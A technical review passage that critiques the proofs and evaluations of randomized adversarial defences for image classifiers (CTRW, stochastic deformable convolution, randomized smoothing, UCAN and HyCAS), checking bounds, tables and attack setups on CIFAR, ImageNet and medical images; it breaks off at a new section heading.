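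The layer multiplies every entry of a feature map x by its own random weight:

W = μ + σ ⊙ δ, output = W ⊙ x

Each entry of δ is a standard Gaussian number. Because the randomness sits entirely in δ, gradient descent can adjust μ and σ like any other parameters. In the main experiments the layer comes just before the first convolution, so it acts on the image itself. Each training step works as follows:

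1. Draw δ and attack a batch of images with ten steps of PGD, using this one draw throughout.
2. Draw a new δ.
3. Update all the weights, including μ and σ, to reduce the loss on the attacked images under the new draw.
4. If the sum of all the σ values has fallen below the floor, raise them.

The objective contains no clean images, and Ma and colleagues rely on the upper bound to protect clean accuracy. However, the algorithm printed in their paper enforces only the lower bound. They estimate the upper bound separately and compare it with a sweep over noise levels.

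### The lower bound

Ma, Dong and Xu (2023) prove both bounds in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness through Random Sampling under Constraints*. The proof of the lower bound has four steps.

1. By the chain rule, the gradient at the layer's input is W ⊙ u, where u is the gradient that arrives from the later layers.
2. If two draws W₁ and W₂ give almost the same output, assume that u points the same way in both. The similarity of the two input gradients is then about cos(W₁, W₂).
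3. Require this cosine to be at most a small number ε. This is the same as W₁·W₂ ≤ ε′, where ε′ = ε‖W₁‖‖W₂‖.
4. Hold W₁ fixed and treat ε′ as a constant. The product W₁·W₂ is then Gaussian over the second draw, so the requirement holds with probability

Φ( (ε′ − Σ W₁ᵢμᵢ) / √(Σ W₁ᵢ²σᵢ²) )

The proof uses a different expression in the last step. It puts Σμᵢ in the numerator and the product Σσᵢ · Σ|W₁ᵢ| in the denominator, and arrives at this condition:

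Σσᵢ ≥ (ε′ − Σμᵢ) / (α Σ|W₁ᵢ|)

If it holds, the cosine is supposed to be at most ε with probability above Φ(α), for a chosen negative α.

A negative α means that the guaranteed probability is below one half, and more noise can't raise it to one half. The average of W₁·W₂ is positive when the means are large, and the threshold ε′ lies below that average, so less than half of the distribution falls below ε′ however wide the noise makes it. Ma and colleagues concede that this guarantee looks weak and use experiments to support it.

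The substitution in the denominator is a worse problem. Suppose there are 3,072 weights, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, all with μ = 1 and σ = 2/3. The correct standard deviation is about 44, but the product used in the proof is about 6.5 million. With α = −0.001, the condition holds by a wide margin, and the lemma implies a cosine near zero in almost half of all pairs of draws, but the actual cosine is close to 0.69 in nearly every pair.

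For many independent weights, the typical cosine is about

Σμᵢ² / (Σμᵢ² + Σσᵢ²)

so the similarity depends on the size of σ relative to μ. If all the weights have the same μ and σ, bringing the cosine down to 0.25 takes σ = 1.73μ. A floor on σ alone guarantees nothing, because training can enlarge μ instead, and the batch normalization after the convolution can undo the change of scale.

The assumption in step 2 is also doubtful. Two networks can give nearly identical class scores on an image but have very different gradients there, and much of the case for randomized defences depends on this possibility.

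Since Σμᵢ is usually no larger than Σ|W₁ᵢ|, the floor for the sum of σ is usually at most 1/|α|, and Ma and colleagues simplify it to that value. They set |α| to 0.001, which gives a floor of 1,000. Choosing α by hand is therefore the same as choosing the noise level directly.

They also counted how often the cosine between two draws met the requirement. It did so in 45.6% of samples on CIFAR-10 and 41.2% on CIFAR-100, and in none without the floor. They take the result as confirmation. But Φ(−0.001) is 49.96%, so both shares are below the promised minimum, by far more than chance allows in 10,000 samples. (The text mentions 100,000 samples, but the listed counts and ratios imply 10,000.)

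The same measurement implies a μ that seems too small for the network's accuracy. The lowest cosine on CIFAR-10 was −0.056. With 3,072 independent weights, the cosine between two draws has a standard deviation of about 0.018, and the lowest of 10,000 values is usually almost four standard deviations below the average. The average cosine would then be about 0.014, and μ would be only about an eighth of σ. Such a layer would randomly reverse the sign of about 45% of the pixel values in every draw, and it is hard to see how a network could classify 84% of those images correctly. The published results don't include the values of μ, so this can't be checked.

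If μ really is this small, prediction bias is not a useful measure for CTRW, because holding the noise at its mean would leave a nearly blank image, which the network was not trained on.

### The upper bound

The ceiling should keep the score of the correct class, Y, from changing much between draws. The proof starts from the difference Y₁ − Y₂ and moves the random weights through the network to the last layer. To do this it assumes that the later layers H satisfy

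H(W ⊙ x) = H(W) ⊙ H(x)

This is nearly true for ReLU, since ReLU(ab) equals ReLU(a) · ReLU(b) unless a and b are both negative, an exception the supplement notes. The supplement also claims that the rule holds for the linear parts of the network, where it generally fails. For a layer that adds two inputs, with W = (1, 1) and x = (1, 1), the left side is 2 and the right side is 2 × 2 = 4. Convolutions add inputs this way at every position, so the rule is wrong even without noise.

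Granting the assumption, the random weights arrive at the last layer as μ′ + σ̃ ⊙ δ. When one draw's score is subtracted from the other's, μ′ cancels:

Y₁ − Y₂ = (σ̃ ⊙ (δ₁ − δ₂) ⊙ xₙ₋₁) · Wₙ

Here xₙ₋₁ is the input to the last layer in the network without noise, and Wₙ is that layer's weights. Each entry of δ₁ − δ₂ has variance 2. The lemma states that Y₁ − Y₂ stays below a tolerance ε_y with probability at least Φ(β/√2) if

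Σσ′ᵢ ≤ ε_y / (β xₙ₋₁·Wₙ)

where σ′ is σ̃ multiplied by the last layer's weights.

The ceiling limits the spread between draws but not the shift in the average output. Suppose a 3 × 3 filter in the first convolution detects vertical edges across three colour channels, with nine weights of +0.2 on the left, nine of −0.2 on the right and zeros between them. On a flat patch where every value is 1, its output is 0 at mean noise if μ is the same everywhere. With σ = 2/3, the random weights give this output a standard deviation of 0.57. After the ReLU, the average output is 0.23 even though the patch contains no edge (leaving out batch normalization, which only shifts and rescales the signal).

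Even as a limit on spread, the guarantee is very weak. Ma and colleagues set β to 0.01, which makes the probability that Y₁ − Y₂ is below the tolerance at least 50.3%. Because the two draws come from the same distribution, that probability is at least 50% for any positive tolerance and any noise level. A useful limit would apply to the absolute difference. If Y₁ − Y₂ is Gaussian and the one-sided probability is 50.3%, the absolute difference is below the tolerance with a probability of only 0.6%.

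They set the ceiling on the sum of σ at about 2,400 but don't state the tolerance ε_y they used. The ceiling is proportional to ε_y, so changing the tolerance would change the ceiling by the same factor.

### Results and where the noise settled

Ma and colleagues tested two architectures on two datasets, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. WRN-34 is a wide 34-layer residual network. Each cell gives accuracy with adversarial training alone, then with CTRW added.

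| Network, dataset | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.84%, 83.69% | 56.70%, 66.49% | 52.16%, 69.48% | 47.69%, 73.56% |
| WRN-34, CIFAR-10 | 85.27%, 85.87% | 60.65%, 66.72% | 55.06%, 71.34% | 52.24%, 74.23% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 55.81%, 56.63% | 31.33%, 38.85% | 28.71%, 42.01% | 24.48%, 45.58% |
| WRN-34, CIFAR-100 | 60.11%, 60.62% | 35.40%, 40.33% | 31.69%, 44.33% | 28.36%, 50.47% |

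Clean accuracy rose in all four rows, but this doesn't show that the noise was harmless to it. When Ma and colleagues trained the layer without a floor, σ fell towards zero for most pixels, and ResNet-18 still reached 83.64% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. This network had little noise left, yet it showed 1.80 of the 1.85 points gained. Its accuracy under PGD was 54.59%, which is 29.1 points below its clean accuracy. The floor therefore accounts for almost all of the rise in measured robustness, but only 0.05 points of the rise in clean accuracy.

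In the supplement's smaller residual networks, which have 20 to 56 layers, CTRW raised clean accuracy by 1.3 to 4.3 points. Part of this gain may come from a weaker training attack. The attack uses one draw of the random weights and the weight update uses another, so the attacked images do less damage than in ordinary adversarial training. Weaker training attacks usually lead to higher clean accuracy and lower real robustness.

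The supplement also compares CTRW with earlier randomized defences on these networks. CTRW's accuracy under PGD was 66% to 69%, against 44% to 49% for Parametric Noise Injection, whose clean accuracy was 2.3 to 5.3 points higher. The figures for Learn2Perturb and Adv-BNN are less trustworthy because both are listed at exactly 54.62% under PGD for three different networks, which is almost certainly a copying error.

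In a plot of the trained values, the constrained noise levels (σ) fall between about 0.667 and 0.671. This narrow range suggests that training pushed each weight's σ down toward a minimum of 2/3. One diagram of the method shows a minimum for each σ, but the text describes a minimum for their sum. With σ = 2/3 for all 3,072 weights, the sum would be 2,048, twice the stated minimum.

With σ fixed at the lower bound, the middle of the range and the upper bound, accuracy under PGD was 67.75%, 67.50% and 66.06%, respectively. CTRW reached 69.48%, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the adaptability of trained noise levels. But if all the trained values lie within 1% of each other, they barely differ from a fixed σ, and something else must have produced the gain.

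### The sweep over noise levels

To test the bounds, Ma and colleagues varied the sum of σ from 1 to about 6,000 on CIFAR-10. Reducing it from 1,024 to 1 lowered robust accuracy from 67.72% to 54.59% and clean accuracy from 85.05% to 83.64%. Above roughly 2,400, both accuracies fell as the noise grew, and the gap between them stayed near 14 points.

In the sweep, a moderate amount of noise gave the best measured robustness. This is useful, but a search by hand could also find it, and it can't confirm the bounds because their free constants could have placed them elsewhere. The gap was about the same for the best network as for much worse, noisier ones.

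The clean accuracies in the sweep don't fit well with the other results. Clean accuracy was 85.05% at a sum of 1,024 but 82.62% with σ fixed at the lower bound of about 1,000, although accuracy under PGD was almost identical (67.72% and 67.75%). Redrawing the noise changes the result far less than this, since repeated tests of one network had a standard deviation of 0.20 points. The 2.4-point gap must come from separate training runs or a difference in setup, and it is larger than the 1.85 points by which CTRW appeared to improve clean accuracy.

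### Where the random weights go

Ma and colleagues also moved the layer. Placing it before later blocks of ResNet-18 gave less robustness than placing it before the first convolution. Around that convolution they compared four positions:

| Position of the random weights | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its input | 83.69% | 69.27% | 14.4 |
| On its output | 78.06% | 59.14% | 18.9 |
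| On input and output | 72.69% | 49.52% | 23.2 |
| On its filters | 68.11% | 55.34% | 12.8 |

Noise on both sides of the convolution left the network less robust than adversarial training alone. Noise on the filters had the smallest gap and the lowest clean accuracy.

The comparison may not isolate the effect of where the noise is added, because the other settings stayed the same. A first layer with 64 filters produces 65,536 output values from the 3,072 input values. A floor of 1,000 on the sum of the σ values therefore requires an average σ of only 0.015 on the output, but 0.33 on the input. If the program instead enforced a minimum on each σ, the output would receive far more noise in total.

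### Noise without adversarial training

Without adversarial training, ResNet-18 had 84.17% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD. Adding CTRW raised these to 84.61% and 3.44%. This gain of about 3 points in robustness compares with 17 points when the network was adversarially trained.

An ordinary network is so fragile that an attack can lose most of its strength and still succeed. If only a tenth of the attack carries over from one draw to the next, that tenth may still be enough to change the class. An attack on an adversarially trained network needs nearly its full strength, so the same loss leaves many more images correctly classified. The 17 points therefore depend heavily on how well the attacker copes with the noise.

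The clean accuracies in this experiment are low for networks trained on clean images. Dhillon and colleagues' 20-layer residual network reached 89.8% on the same dataset. The 0.44-point rise is therefore weak evidence about how the noise affects clean accuracy in a well-trained classifier.

### Attacks in the wrong order

Accuracy should fall from FGSM to PGD to AutoAttack. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it does fall with adversarial training alone, from 56.70% to 52.16% to 47.69%, but with CTRW it rises from 66.49% to 69.48% to 73.56%. The other three rows of the results table show the same reversal.

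FGSM and PGD alter images within the same pixel limit, so a PGD search that worked properly would find changes at least as harmful as FGSM's. If it finds less harmful ones, the search is going in the wrong direction. The most likely reason is that Ma and colleagues drew the noise once, kept that draw for all the steps of the attack, and then classified the altered image with another draw.

FGSM moves every pixel by the full limit, in a direction that partly reflects what all draws have in common. PGD reaches the limit within a few steps and spends the rest adapting the image to the one sampled network available to it. This adaptation makes the attack stronger against a deterministic classifier, but against CTRW it fits the image to a network that the defender won't use and removes some of the changes that would have worked on every draw. As expected under this explanation, increasing the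 number of steps from 10 to 100 left accuracy at about 69%. On ImageNet, accuracy was slightly higher after 50 steps than after 10 (60.16% against 59.29%).

MIFGSM, a five-step attack that adds a share of its earlier gradients to each new one, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy the most at this limit, to 65.47%. Robust accuracy can't be higher than accuracy under the most successful attack within the limit, so based on the published results it is at most 65.47% rather than 69.48%, which widens the gap from 14.2 to at least 18.2 points.

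AutoAttack's stopping rule probably inflates the results further, as it seems to have done for random projection filters. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traces the problem to AutoAttack's code, which accepts an altered image after a single wrong prediction. If an image fools 30% of draws, an attack that tries ten draws has a 97% chance of getting at least one error and stopping, but the defender's next draw is still correct 70% of the time. The paper corrects this by running each candidate 20 times and keeping the one with the lowest accuracy. It tests purification defences, which add noise to an image and then remove it with a generative model. For one of them, the correction reduced accuracy from 57.81% to 46.88%.

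The two anomalies can occur separately. For random projection filters on a wide residual network, *Enhance DNN Adversarial Robustness and Efficiency via Injecting Noise to Non-Essential Neurons* (2024) reports accuracy of 63.50% under FGSM, 62.18% under PGD and 68.25% under AutoAttack, so only the AutoAttack result is out of order. This fits the idea that AutoAttack's stopping rule favours random defences in general, while the fixed draw is a more specific weakness of the CTRW tests.

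Attacks that search for the smallest successful change are even less informative here, because a little noise makes them fail. DeepFool, one such attack, reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0.35% but left CTRW's at 82.45%. The network trained without a lower bound on the noise had little noise left, yet its accuracy was still 78.39%.

The supplement adds two attacks that don't use gradients. Under Square Attack, CTRW had 77.73% accuracy, compared with 54.68% for the baseline. Under Pixle, which rearranges pixels, it had 72.14%, compared with 8.10%. Noisy scores mislead such attacks too, so these results are little evidence of robustness to an attacker who can average the scores.

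### Redrawing the noise during the attack

In a section on expectation over transformation, Ma and colleagues report a test in which the attack draws fresh noise at every step. This attack is weaker than one that averages over many draws within each step. They also retrained the network with the same kind of fresh-noise attack.

The paper doesn't give the accuracy for this test. It reports only that accuracy was 6.8% higher than the baseline's and 13.4% lower than that of the network in the standard test. These differences imply two different accuracies, whether they are read as percentage points (59.0% and 56.1%) or as relative changes (55.7% and 60.2%).

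Either way, CTRW's advantage over adversarial training alone shrinks from 17.3 points to between 3.5 and 8. If clean accuracy remained at 83.69%, the gap between clean and robust accuracy would be 23 to 28 points, close to the 29.7 points of the network without noise.

Ma and colleagues explain that their training makes the gradients of two draws as different as possible, and that redrawing at every step may bring the attack's gradient closer to the one that matters at test time. This is a fair explanation of why averaging works. Because the network was retrained, the test doesn't show how the original CTRW network would perform under the same attack. It could do worse, since it wasn't trained against such an attack.

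### Stochastic deformable convolution

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness via Deformable Convolution with Stochasticity*, moved the randomness from the values in the network to its structure. An ordinary convolution reads its inputs from a fixed grid around each position, and a deformable convolution shifts the grid points by learned offsets. Their version, DCS, replaces the learned offsets with a random mask, so each draw reads the input at different points.

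Ma, Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the change. The settings for noise added to data may suit one dataset but not another, while a random structure doesn't depend on the data. They also state that randomness always reduces clean accuracy and that researchers on random defences have seldom studied this trade-off. In the CTRW results, however, clean accuracy rose. Their theoretical analysis again weighs gradient similarity against inference on clean images, and it leads to a revised form of adversarial training. They claim the best robustness and clean accuracy among random defences.

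Choosing reading points at random doesn't remove prediction bias, because the ReLU after the convolution still shifts the average output. If each filter weight reads from one of several points, the average filter over draws reads a little from all of them. This blurs fine detail, so a network with the mask held at its mean may classify worse than one using any single draw. As with random projection filters, comparing single-draw with averaged accuracy would be more informative than testing the mean mask.

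*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, from a separate group, compares the two defences on medical images. The accuracies below are averaged over five training seeds, with CTRW first and DCS second in each cell. APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD with automatic step-size selection, and the perturbation limit is 8/255.

| Dataset | Clean | APGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
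|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 88.4%, 87.2% | 85.1%, 82.4% | 84.5%, 81.7% |
| Colorectal tissue | 90.4%, 90.3% | 87.6%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 83.3% |
| Skin lesions | 74.3%, 73.2% | 64.7%, 62.9% | 63.3%, 61.4% |
| Retinal photographs | 76.4%, 76.4% | 70.1%, 66.8% | 69.7%, 65.3% |

CTRW was more accurate under attack than its successor, DCS, on all four datasets, and also at a perturbation limit of 16/255. Its lead at 8/255 was 2 to 4 points, but the standard deviations between seeds were also 2 to 4 points, so no single result is conclusive. Still, the consistency of the lead is evidence against the claim that DCS generalises better across datasets.

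In this comparison AutoAttack lowers accuracy more than APGD, as it should. But the gap on chest X-rays is 3.3 points, compared with 14.4 for ordinary adversarial training, and a gap that small raises the same doubt as the CIFAR-10 results. The APGD test used five random restarts, which give the attacker more attempts. But unless the attacker averages each gradient over several draws of the random weights, every attempt can still target a different network from the one that classifies the image.

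## Randomized smoothing: one noise level sets both the bias and the guarantee

In randomized smoothing, the defender adds Gaussian noise to the image, runs a base network on many noisy copies and outputs the class that wins most often. If f(x) is the class that the base network gives to image x, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + σε) = c)

where ε holds one independent standard Gaussian number per pixel value. Here the averaged prediction is itself the classifier, so the protection doesn't depend on hiding a draw from the attacker.

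Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how far the attacker must move the image to change the outcome of the vote. If the winning class has probability p > ½, no change with a Euclidean length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the prediction. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this certified radius R is about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst possible base classifier, the one whose probability for the winning class falls fastest from p as the attacker moves the input away from x. This classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the attack. After a move of length a, the probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − a/σ), which reaches ½ at a = R. The total variation bound of Pinot and colleagues guarantees a radius of only 0.52 in the same example, because it ignores how p limits the drop in probability.

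The defender has to estimate p from a sample, and uses a lower confidence bound on p in its place. With 100,000 draws and 99.9% confidence, this bound can't exceed 0.99993 even if every draw agrees, so the certified radius never exceeds about 3.8σ. If the bound is below ½, the classifier abstains.

### Accuracy and radius at different noise levels

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) report the shares of correct, abstained and wrong predictions for Cohen and colleagues' method. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, measured certified radii on CIFAR-10 using networks trained and tested at the same noise level. The table combines these results, and its last column counts the radius of a wrong prediction as zero.

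| σ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Mean radius, correct images | Mean radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81.4% | 3.8% | 14.8% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 74.8% | 8.6% | 16.6% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 65.2% | 16.6% | 18.2% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 47.2% | 29.0% | 23.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |

The two sources agree well. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives 82%, 75%, 64% and 47% as the shares of correct images.

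Raising σ from 0.12 to 1.00 triples the radius on correctly classified images but lowers clean accuracy by 34 points. Abstentions account for about three quarters of that loss. Always predicting the most frequent class would classify some of the abstained images correctly, but without a guarantee from the one-probability formula.

No single noise level is best for every radius. In a 2026 rerun of plain smoothing on CIFAR-10, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* reports clean accuracy of 75.3% at σ = 0.25 and 65.2% at σ = 0.5. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy (the share of images classified correctly with a certified radius at least that large) was 43.4% at σ = 0.25 and 41.3% at σ = 0.5. At radius 1.0, it was 23.2% at σ = 0.5 but zero at σ = 0.25, which can't certify radii beyond about 0.95.

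The usual pixel limit of 8/255 allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10. At radius 1.75, plain smoothing certifies about 9% of images.

### Why bounded decision regions shrink

A class's decision region is the set of inputs that the base network assigns to that class. If a flat boundary separates two classes, noise is equally likely to move a point on the boundary to either side, so smoothing leaves the boundary where it was.

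When one class occupies a convex region, such as a disc, and the other class surrounds it, smoothing shrinks the inner class's region at every noise level above zero. A tangent line at any point on the disc's edge has the whole disc on one side. Noise added at that point lands on that side half the time, and some of those draws miss the disc, so the inner class gets less than half the vote at its own edge.

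This shift is prediction bias. Let f output 1 inside a disc of radius 1 and 0 outside it. At the centre, the output at mean noise is 1, but the average output is

1 − e^(−1/(2σ²))

At σ = 0.5 this is 0.86, so the bias is −0.14 and the smoothed classifier still predicts the inner class at the centre. At σ = 0.9 it is 0.46, which is below one half. The inner class's probability is highest at the centre, so the smoothed classifier no longer predicts that class anywhere.

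The disc also shows why a moderate σ often gives the largest certified radius. With 100,000 draws, the radius at the centre is about 0.46 at σ = 0.12, where the number of draws limits it. It rises to about 0.8 at σ = 0.25, falls to about 0.5 at σ = 0.5, and disappears above σ = 0.85.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose there are c classes and d input values, and a class's whole region fits inside a ball of radius ρ. The proof has three steps:

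1. The smoothed region can't extend beyond the smoothed version of the ball.
2. Within the ball, the centre has the highest probability of a noisy copy landing inside.
3. A class needs a probability of at least 1/c to win, and the centre falls below this when σ is large enough.

The region must vanish once

σ > ρ√(c/d)

and it must already be smaller than before, judged by the smallest ball that contains it, once σ > ρ√(c/(2(d − 1))).

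The dependence on dimension comes from the length of the noise vector, which is close to σ√d when d is large. On CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, noise with σ = 0.5 moves an image by about 28 units in almost every draw, so a region has to be very wide for the noisy copies to land inside it. When one of two classes occupies a ball of radius 1, Mohapatra and colleagues find that its region vanishes after smoothing at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at 0.141 in 50. Their general bound is looser, at 0.2 for 50 dimensions.

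If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every image lies within √d/2 of the midpoint of that range. For two classes, the bound then implies that a class confined to this ball gets no certificate above σ ≈ 0.71, whatever the dimension. In high dimensions the actual limit is close to 0.5. Networks trained with σ = 1.00 still certify many images, so their decision regions must extend far beyond the range of valid pixels. The theorem explains how classes can disappear, but predicting a trained network's loss also requires knowing the shape of its decision regions.

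Mohapatra and colleagues also consider regions that extend to infinity inside a cone. Such a region never vanishes, but strong enough noise pushes its tip back. For an exact cone, the tip moves a distance proportional to σ. On CIFAR-10, the result covers cones with an angle of up to 83.2° between axis and side. This condition is much stricter than the angle suggests, because in 3,072 dimensions nearly all directions lie within a few degrees of perpendicular to the axis. Even the widest of these cones contains fewer than one direction in ten billion.

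### Which classes lose accuracy

Smoothing takes territory from some classes and gives it to others. For the CIFAR-10 networks trained with noise, Mohapatra and colleagues report these mean accuracies for the worst and best class:

| σ | Worst class | Best class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% |

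In one highlighted case, accuracy on cats fell from 67% to 22% as the noise level σ rose from 0.12 to 1.00. Súkeník and colleagues repeat these figures and call the imbalance a serious fairness problem.

Each row comes from separately trained networks, so the decline reflects both prediction bias and the effects of training with noise. Mohapatra and colleagues separated the two effects by smoothing a network trained without noise, leaving its weights unchanged. Before smoothing, its class accuracies ranged from 78% to 96%. At σ = 0.25, at least eight of the ten classes had zero accuracy and the best had 72%. At σ = 0.5, at least eight were still at zero and the best had 98%, so the smoothed network predicted the same class for nearly every image. On ImageNet, the accuracy of the median class fell from 78% to 10% at σ = 0.25.

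Smoothing shrinks the regions of compact classes, and training with noise partly counteracts this. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that compact classes have more of their examples near the boundary, so noisy training copies push their regions outward. The two effects don't cancel exactly. At σ = 1.00, training on 10 noisy copies of each image per step instead of one raised the worst class's accuracy from 22% to 28%, but 50 copies lowered it to 3%.

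The geometry may not fully explain why cats suffer most. Súkeník and colleagues, summarising the earlier work, say that cats lie more often in bounded, convex regions, while ships lie in regions that expand. Neither group measured the shapes of these regions in a trained image network. Cats could also have smaller margins, which would make them suffer more under any kind of noise. Counting which classes the misclassified cats are assigned to, and comparing the result with the same network's predictions at mean noise, would help separate the two explanations.

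### Choosing σ separately for each image

Using less noise near a decision boundary and more noise far from it, as a remedy, can invalidate the certificate. The certificate compares the clean image with every possible attacked version, and these versions may receive different noise if σ depends on the image.

In high dimensions, even a small difference in σ between neighbouring images can rule out a certificate. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.50 has a length of about 27.7 and noise with σ = 0.45 a length of about 24.9, and each varies by only about 0.3 from draw to draw. A worst-case base classifier could therefore distinguish the two noise levels almost perfectly and give a different output for each. Súkeník and colleagues show that if p = 0.999 at an image, no certificate can cover a neighbouring image whose σ is less than 95.3% as large on CIFAR-10, or less than 99.4% as large on ImageNet.

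One rule sets σ based on an image's distance to nearby training images, and changes it slowly enough to keep the guarantee. The rule made little difference to clean accuracy or to the imbalance between classes. At a base σ of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 67.3% with the rule and 67.4% with constant noise, and the standard deviation of the class accuracies was 12.0 points with the rule and 12.2 with constant noise. However, the rule certified larger radii for some images at low noise levels, where the sampling limit is most restrictive.

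### Noise in a hidden layer

Before Cohen and colleagues, Lecuyer and colleagues (2019) derived a guarantee for noisy classifiers from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much one person's data can affect a published result. Their defence, PixelDP, can add the noise after the first layers instead of to the image. In that case, the defender needs a bound on how much those layers amplify a change to the image.

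Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the noise, the largest factor by which they can stretch a distance. An image change of length a moves the noisy layer's input by at most La, so the certificate for Gaussian noise becomes

R = σΦ⁻¹(p) / L

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and L = 4, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.16. Without a bound on L, there is no guarantee. Multiplying all the features by 10 raises p by making the noise weaker relative to them, but it also multiplies L by 10.

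When the noise is added at a hidden layer, the regions that shrink are sets of feature vectors, and the length of the noise depends on the number of features in that layer. A hidden layer could be a better place for noise if the early layers separate the classes well without stretching small image changes. However, multiplying the bounds of successive layers often gives a much larger L than the network's true value. For example, ten layers that can each double a distance have a combined bound of 1,024.

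### Asymmetric noise

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, present UCAN, which gives each pixel its own noise level and can also add a fixed offset to the image. If sᵢ is the factor by which UCAN scales the noise on pixel i, the attacker's changes δᵢ are harmless as long as

√( Σ(δᵢ/sᵢ)² ) ≤ R

where R is the radius from the ordinary formula, with p measured under the new noise. The guaranteed distance in every direction is R times the smallest sᵢ. Hong and colleagues also report a second measure based on volume, which uses the geometric mean of the sᵢ. For two pixels with factors of 0.5 and 2, the volume measure equals R, but the guarantee in the weakest direction is only R/2.

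They test three ways to choose the noise: a fixed pattern with less noise near the centre of the image, a map learned for the whole dataset, and a map that a small network generates for each image. The per-image map gave by far the best results. The table compares it with their figures for Cohen and colleagues' method and with the hybrid design described below, all at σ = 0.5. The first number in each cell is for CIFAR-10 and the second is for ImageNet.

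| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing | 83%, 67% | 43%, 49% | 22%, 37% | 7%, 19% |
| UCAN, noise chosen per image | 85%, 65% | 81%, 62% | 77%, 58% | 68%, 50% |
| Hybrid convolutions | 80.7%, 69.2% | 54.8%, 53.9% | 36.8%, 41.1% | 12.5%, 24.8% |

The figures for plain smoothing probably use the best noise level for each radius, since no single σ in the earlier experiments reaches all of them.

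UCAN's results suggest that it removes the trade-off almost entirely, but its certificate assumes that the defender computes the noise from the clean image. Hong and colleagues prove that the prediction stays the same if an attacker changes the image while the noise map and the offset stay fixed. A deployed classifier has to compute both from the image it receives, which may already be altered. Earlier methods with image-dependent noise dealt with this by storing the parameters. Hong and colleagues consider this unnecessary because their noise depends only on the clean input.

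The formula puts no limit on the offset, which makes the weakness easy to see. A generator could classify the image itself and add a bright pattern that encodes its answer. The base network would then only have to recognize the pattern, which it would do correctly in almost every noisy draw. The certificate would be large even if a tiny change to the image could fool the generator into adding the wrong pattern. Hong and colleagues observe that their trained generator does produce large offsets to compensate for strong noise. The per-image results are therefore not evidence of robustness in a system that recomputes its noise for each incoming image.

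The fixed pattern and the dataset-wide map avoid this problem because neither depends on the image. They improved the certified radius only slightly, and the fixed pattern worsened results on CIFAR-10. They helped mostly on the volume measure.

### Hybrid convolutions

Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity (HyCAS) keeps Gaussian noise on the image and adds random projection filters and random masks inside the network. It replaces each convolution with three parallel streams and takes a weighted average of their outputs. It rescales the filters so that they shouldn't increase the distance between two inputs, and each mask can at most double that distance.

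HyCAS computes two certificates. One is the usual radius σΦ⁻¹(p) for the smoothed classifier. The other fixes the internal randomness, leaves out the image noise and uses the network's Lipschitz bound. If each score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance and the top two differ by Δ, the prediction can't change within a distance of Δ/4, so a difference of 2 gives a radius of 0.5. HyCAS reports the label whose certificate has the larger radius.

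Each certificate applies only to its own classifier, so it may not hold for the combination. Suppose smoothing certifies "cat" with radius 0.3 and the Lipschitz method certifies "cat" with radius 0.1. At a distance of 0.25, the smoothed classifier must still predict "cat", but its radius may have fallen to 0.05. The Lipschitz classifier could predict "dog" there with radius 0.15. HyCAS would then choose "dog", which has the larger radius, even though it had certified "cat" up to 0.3.

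Each block can double a distance, so the Lipschitz bound for a stack of n blocks is 2^n, not 2 as one passage of the paper claims. The training procedure corrects for this by scaling down the last layer, but that shrinks the lead Δ and therefore the certificate. The limits on the filters rely partly on a short iterative estimate that tends to be too low. An appendix describes masks computed partly from the layer's own features, and the factor of 2 would not follow for these masks.

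On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, HyCAS certified 36.8% of images at radius 1.0, against 23.2% for the rerun of plain smoothing. The paper seems to overstate HyCAS's lead on ImageNet by listing the baseline figures under the wrong radii. For plain smoothing at σ = 0.5, it lists 36.8% at radius 0.5, 28.7% at 0.75 and zero from 1.0 upwards, while Hong and colleagues list 37% at radius 1.0 and 28% at 1.5. If Hong and colleagues' figures are right, HyCAS leads by 4 or 5 points at radius 1.5, rather than 32.7.

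Some entries for σ = 0.25 are also hard to explain. Several other smoothing methods have certified accuracies above zero at radius 1.5, but the standard certificate would need about 7 billion draws per image to reach that radius. If HyCAS's figure of 8.5% at radius 2.0 on CIFAR-10 is correct, it must come from the method's Lipschitz certificate.

More noise still lowers HyCAS's clean accuracy. On chest X-rays, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 increased certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 38.6% to 41.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 81.6% to 71.7%.

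## Attacks that average over the noise

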